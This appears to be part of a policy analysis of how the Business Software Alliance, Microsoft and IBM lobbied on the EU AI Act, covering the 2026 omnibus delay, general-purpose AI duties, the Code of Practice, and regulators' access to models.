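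In April 2026, before the final negotiations, the BSA asked the Parliament and the Council to preserve the Commission's simplifications and avoid new burdens. It was one of many groups lobbying for changes. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology association, says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025.

The Parliament and the Council adopted the omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the adopted text, which gave the BSA some of what it wanted:

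| Subject | The BSA's position | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Welcomed a link to standards, then asked for clear timelines | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems |
| Sensitive data | Supported its use to reduce bias | Allows more companies to use it, if strictly necessary and with safeguards |
| Monitoring after sale | Wanted simpler rules | Guidance with a voluntary template replaces a binding template |
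| Overlap with product laws | Wanted closer alignment | Most rules for AI in machinery move to the machinery law |
| Duties along the supply chain | Opposed additions | Adds specific duties and fines |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay by citing late standards and national authorities that were not ready. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules could have started earlier if standards were ready, with two dates as the latest possible start. The final law dropped the link to standards and kept those two dates, so the change did not shorten the delay.

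*Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, opposed the delay and asked for any postponement to be unconditional and non-renewable. The fixed dates make the postponement unconditional, but legislators could still extend it by amending the Act again.

BEUC also opposed a longer grace period for systems already on the market, but the adopted text extends it. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it after the rules start without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Business software changes often, so how long a product stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

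The omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", a term the BSA had called unclear in 2021. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, service efficiency or performance optimisation no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The new definition does not exclude systems just because a person reviews their output, so the BSA is asking for guidelines that exclude more systems than the law does.

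Industry got less on registration than the Commission had offered. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had judged exempt under Article 6(3). The negotiators dropped that idea, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), and shortened the registration form instead. Providers must still state which of the four conditions for exemption they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons. Outsiders can therefore see that a company has claimed an exemption, but will find it harder to judge whether the claim is sound.

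The BSA's clearest defeat was on the supply chain. The omnibus specifies what an original provider must give a customer that turns its system into a high-risk one: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It also adds fines for non-compliance, though providers that clearly rule out such changes remain exempt.

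## What has the BSA asked for on general-purpose AI, and where do Microsoft and IBM stand?

In 2022 the BSA wanted the AI Act to leave out general-purpose AI (GPAI). By late 2023 it was asking for narrower rules instead, and since the Act passed it has tried to limit how far the Commission takes them. Throughout, it has argued that most legal duties should fall on the company that puts an AI model to a risky use, not on the model's developer.

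The BSA opposed specific rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI), but the final Act has a separate chapter on GPAI models. That chapter does not impose the high-risk requirements that the BSA campaigned against in 2022. Microsoft also opposed specific GPAI rules at first, then argued in October 2023 for rules covering only the most capable models. IBM, like the BSA, has asked policymakers for risk-based, technology-neutral regulation.

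### The 2022 statement

In May 2022 France, which then held the Council's presidency, proposed that providers of general-purpose AI should meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management and data. On 27 September the BSA (2022) released a statement it had led, in which ten associations urged the EU institutions to reject the proposal.

The associations argued that the Act would regulate a whole technology instead of specific high-risk uses. They expected this to hurt open-source development and slow the adoption of AI. They also said this approach contradicted the Commission's assessment of how best to legislate, and that the new definitions covered ordinary programming tools.

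### Who should bear the duties?

Tech Monitor reported that the associations gave the example of a developer whose tool extracts information from documents. One customer might use it on government forms and another on university transcripts, and each could customise it further. The developer cannot know which customers will have a high-risk use, so it would have to assess the risks in many sectors in advance. It would also have to monitor the tool after sale, which could expose the developer to personal data in customers' documents.

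The BSA wanted duties assigned according to how a tool is used, because the customer knows why it is using the tool and whom the results will affect. Matteo Quattrocchi, then one of its policy directors, said the duties should go to those "best placed to mitigate challenges and concerns".

Critics replied that a model can have faults before any customer uses it. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, pointed out that models can learn prejudice from their training data or memorise phone numbers and medical documents. The developer can inspect that data, but companies that build on the model usually cannot. They also objected to an exception in the Council's position that would have freed developers from their duties if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses and they had no reason to expect misuse.

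Adam Leon Smith, a UK industry representative to the EU's AI standards group, disputed the BSA's reasoning. He told Tech Monitor that the risk is arguably greater when a customer uses a component in a way its developer did not foresee.

The two sides also disagreed about small companies. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wanted developers to carry most of the duties because they have the money and knowledge to comply. Otherwise, many smaller firms would each have to examine the same model with less access to it. The BSA told Schyns that GPAI rules would keep small developers out of the market and deprive small users of useful tools. Both effects are possible, but far more companies build on large models than train them.

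The BSA's argument supports limits on what a developer must assess but does not justify a full exemption. Although a developer cannot predict how an employer will set up a recruitment tool, it can test whether its model rates the same CV differently under another name. The employer could hide the names but usually could not correct the underlying model.

### Narrower requests in 2023

The BSA signed at least four joint statements about GPAI between 2022 and 2025, and is known to have led only one of them.

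| Date | Leader | Associations | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2022 | BSA | 10 | Keep GPAI out of the Act |
| 29 September 2023 | CCIA Europe | About 15 | Regulate high-risk uses of GPAI, not the technology |
| 27 November 2023 | None named | 6 | Link any special classes of model to risk |
| 26 May 2025 | None named | 10 | Simplify the GPAI Code of Practice |

The BSA also published its own recommendations in July 2023. The comparison here leaves out their part on GPAI.

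CCIA Europe, which represents computer and communications companies, released the September 2023 statement just before a round of trilogue talks. The associations no longer asked negotiators to drop GPAI from the Act, but they wanted any rules to cover only high-risk applications, such as those in healthcare. They also wanted developers to be able to prohibit high-risk uses or limit their liability for what others did, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

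By November the negotiators were discussing special duties for "highly capable" or "high impact" models. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), six associations objected that the proposed criteria for these models had no clear link to risk. They also opposed new copyright requirements and wanted industry and other experts to help shape any duties for foundation models.

They also asked for the Act to "formalize a mechanism" for developers to tell deployers about a model's capabilities and limits. In practice, this would place a duty on model developers, so the BSA had moved from opposing GPAI rules to proposing one, though that rule would help many of its own members comply.

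### How the final Act compares

The final GPAI chapter combines parts of both arguments. Developers have their own duties, but they do not have to assess every way a customer might use a model.

| The associations' request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| No GPAI rules | A separate chapter on GPAI models |
| Rules only for high-risk uses | Basic duties apply whatever the use, with some exemptions for open-source models |
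| Special classes of model only if linked to risk | The Act presumes systemic risk above a threshold of training computation |
| A role for industry in shaping the duties | Providers can take part in drawing up codes of practice |
| A mechanism for sharing information | Model providers must inform companies that build on their models |
| No new copyright duties | Providers need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of training content |

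The match on information sharing is poor evidence of the BSA's influence, because the Parliament's June 2023 position already included duties to inform companies further down the chain. A late-2023 paper from the Council of the EU shows that its presidency also proposed such duties, along with codes of practice.

Others also made the BSA's central argument. By the June 2022 deadline, conservative and liberal groups in the Parliament had tabled amendments under which a company that adapted GPAI for a specific purpose would become the provider. The US government sent the Council's presidency similar objections in September 2022. Google and two larger trade associations, BusinessEurope and DIGITALEUROPE, lobbied along the same lines.

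The most powerful opposition came from governments. On 20 November 2023, a week before the BSA's last statement of that year, France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self regulation" of foundation models, as Kelly reported in *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*. Unlike the BSA, these governments had votes in the Council. Even where the final text resembles a BSA request, nobody can separate the BSA's effect from theirs.

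### The GPAI Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers in general terms, and the GPAI Code of Practice describes practical ways to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with comments from hundreds of organisations. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

In November, the BSA (2024) asked for lighter transparency requirements, copyright measures that covered only training data under a provider's control, and voluntary risk assessments and audits. The request for voluntary risk assessments went too far for models with systemic risk, because the Act itself requires their providers to assess and reduce those risks. The drafters had more freedom over outside audits.

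In May 2025, the BSA and nine other associations criticised a later draft of the code in *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), published by EuroISPA, one of the signatories. They objected to mandatory third-party involvement in risk assessments, complex reporting requirements, some of the copyright measures and unclear effects on companies that build on models. They also warned that a complicated code would deter companies from signing. The BSA (2025) described itself as a co-signatory, alongside ITI and others.

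The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. That day, the BSA (2025) welcomed better protection of trade secrets, more flexibility and a reference to the text and data mining exception in EU copyright law. The exception lets companies copy works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out. The BSA said the changes had "partially addressed" some of its concerns, but did not say which provisions still concerned it.

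The BSA also asked for more time, wrongly saying that the code would become "binding" in less than a month. The Act's GPAI rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the code itself creates no binding obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explained in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

### Regulators' access to models and source code

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access to a GPAI model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. In 2026 the Commission consulted on a draft regulation on how this would work. Access could include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

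The BSA (2026) replied on 9 April that the draft went beyond the Act. Its main requests were these:

- **Source code.** Remove mandatory access, because proprietary information could reach competitors.
- **Model weights.** Remove third-party access and use controlled interfaces, joint testing or secure environments instead.
- **Employee-level access.** Remove the reference to every level of access that a provider gives its staff.
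- **Changes to a system.** Let investigators inspect a system's state but not modify it.
- **Logs.** Remove the Commission's power to make providers switch off logs that track its access.
- **Hosting.** Cover only infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, and approach other hosting companies directly.
- **Procedure.** Hold a structured dialogue before requesting access, and let providers ask for an oral hearing.

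The request on source code is weak because Article 92 explicitly mentions source code. Removing the mention of source code from the regulation would not remove the Commission's power, though the regulation could add safeguards against leaks.

The BSA has a better case on weights, because anyone who stole them could run and retrain the model outside its owner's control. Investigators may still have good reason to retrain a model, for example to test how easily someone could remove its safeguards. They could do this in a secure environment without receiving a copy of the weights, but only if the provider permits retraining there.

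Full logs could show a provider how the Commission tests its model and help it prepare for the next test, but without any logs, the provider could not check whether investigators had kept to their stated purpose. The BSA has suggested a jointly agreed logging protocol, which could reduce both problems.

### Who must label AI content

The BSA has made a similar argument about Article 50, which requires companies to label some AI content and tell people when they are dealing with AI. In February 2026 the BSA (2026) asked the Commission to revise a draft code of practice on these duties. It said the code should not shift responsibilities to model providers where the Act does not assign them, and should set lighter requirements for low-risk uses between businesses.

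The Act's division of responsibility matches the BSA's position. It requires providers of AI *systems* to mark synthetic content, so a company that only supplies the underlying model does not have this duty. But some marking methods work best inside the model, and a small firm that builds an image tool on someone else's model may be unable to add them without the model provider's cooperation.

In June the BSA (2026) asked that the guidelines state more clearly who must tell users they are dealing with AI. If an insurer buys a voice assistant, gives it a human name and writes its greeting, the software company cannot easily control what callers hear first. However, Article 50 requires the provider, here the software company, to design the system so that people are informed. The guidelines could make the insurer responsible if it removed a built-in notice, but they could not excuse the software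 company from building one.

### Microsoft's and IBM's own positions

Microsoft and IBM sit on the BSA's board, but they have also lobbied on general-purpose AI in their own names. In autumn 2022 Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency of the Council, saying it saw "no need" for a specific section on general-purpose AI. It argued that a provider could not meet any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. The BSA took almost the same position that September.

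During the trilogue, Microsoft became more willing to accept some rules. In papers sent to member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government, Microsoft welcomed the Parliament's "more targeted approach" to foundation models but sought to weaken it by asking negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models not placed on the market. On 13 October 2023, it proposed "focusing only on the most capable category of models".

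The BSA's November statement did not endorse that approach. Its objection to capability criteria was closer to Google's earlier position (2023) that a model's size or popularity "does not predict its level of risk". Google is not on the BSA's 2026 membership list, but the BSA wrote the statement with five other associations, so the text may have been a compromise.

Microsoft and the BSA agreed on copyright. Microsoft called the proposed duty to disclose copyrighted training material "disproportionate and burdensome". Microsoft also wanted transparency duties to cover only images, audio and video, but the final Act also covers synthetic text and chatbots.

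IBM's published position is more general. In *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, IBM's Montgomery, Rossi and New asked policymakers to promote transparency, use flexible approaches, distinguish between business models and study emerging risks. They wanted regulation to remain "risk-based and technology neutral", nearly the same terms the BSA used in its November 2023 statement. However, they addressed policymakers in general, and their four requests do not specify where the EU should draw the line between ordinary and highly capable models.

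Microsoft signed the GPAI Code of Practice, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. We have not yet checked the Commission's list of signatories to see whether IBM did.

### What Corporate Europe Observatory found

Corporate Europe Observatory has published three reports that cover GPAI lobbying, but only the first, by Schyns in February 2023, discusses the BSA. It quotes the 2022 statement and the BSA's defence of it. In the same report, Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, alleges that "Big Tech" approached some small firms in his network to sign the statement. He had advised them not to because he saw no benefit for them.

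Toffaletti's account does not name the companies that made the approach or show that the BSA was involved. Schyns also notes that Allied for Startups, which did sign, had Microsoft, Google and other large technology companies as sponsors. Allied for Startups replied that it forms its positions with its member associations. Schyns overstates Microsoft's connection to the BSA by writing that Microsoft created it, when Microsoft was one of six founders.

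The second report, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), has more evidence about Microsoft. Besides the position papers, it cites Microsoft's October proposal, which came four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a top tier of models. The group infers that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the closed talks, which the timing makes plausible.

The report's evidence on trade groups in general mainly shows how active they were. MEPs recorded 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, when the Parliament's rapporteurs proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven of these meetings and Microsoft had four. The Parliament later dropped the proposal in favour of separate duties for foundation models. The group sees this as a lobbying success, but the order of events alone does not prove that lobbying caused the change.

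*Coded for Privileged Access* (Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 2025) reports that model providers, including Microsoft, could attend dedicated workshops with the people leading the drafting of the GPAI Code of Practice, while about 350 other organisations could not. The US government's Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the draft code, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025).

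The strongest evidence in the 2025 report comes from confidential papers by Microsoft and Google. Both companies used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the mandatory list of systemic risks to an optional one, and the drafters did so in the third draft. The group concludes that the two companies coordinated. They could instead have copied the wording from a trade association's paper, but the report does not identify one.
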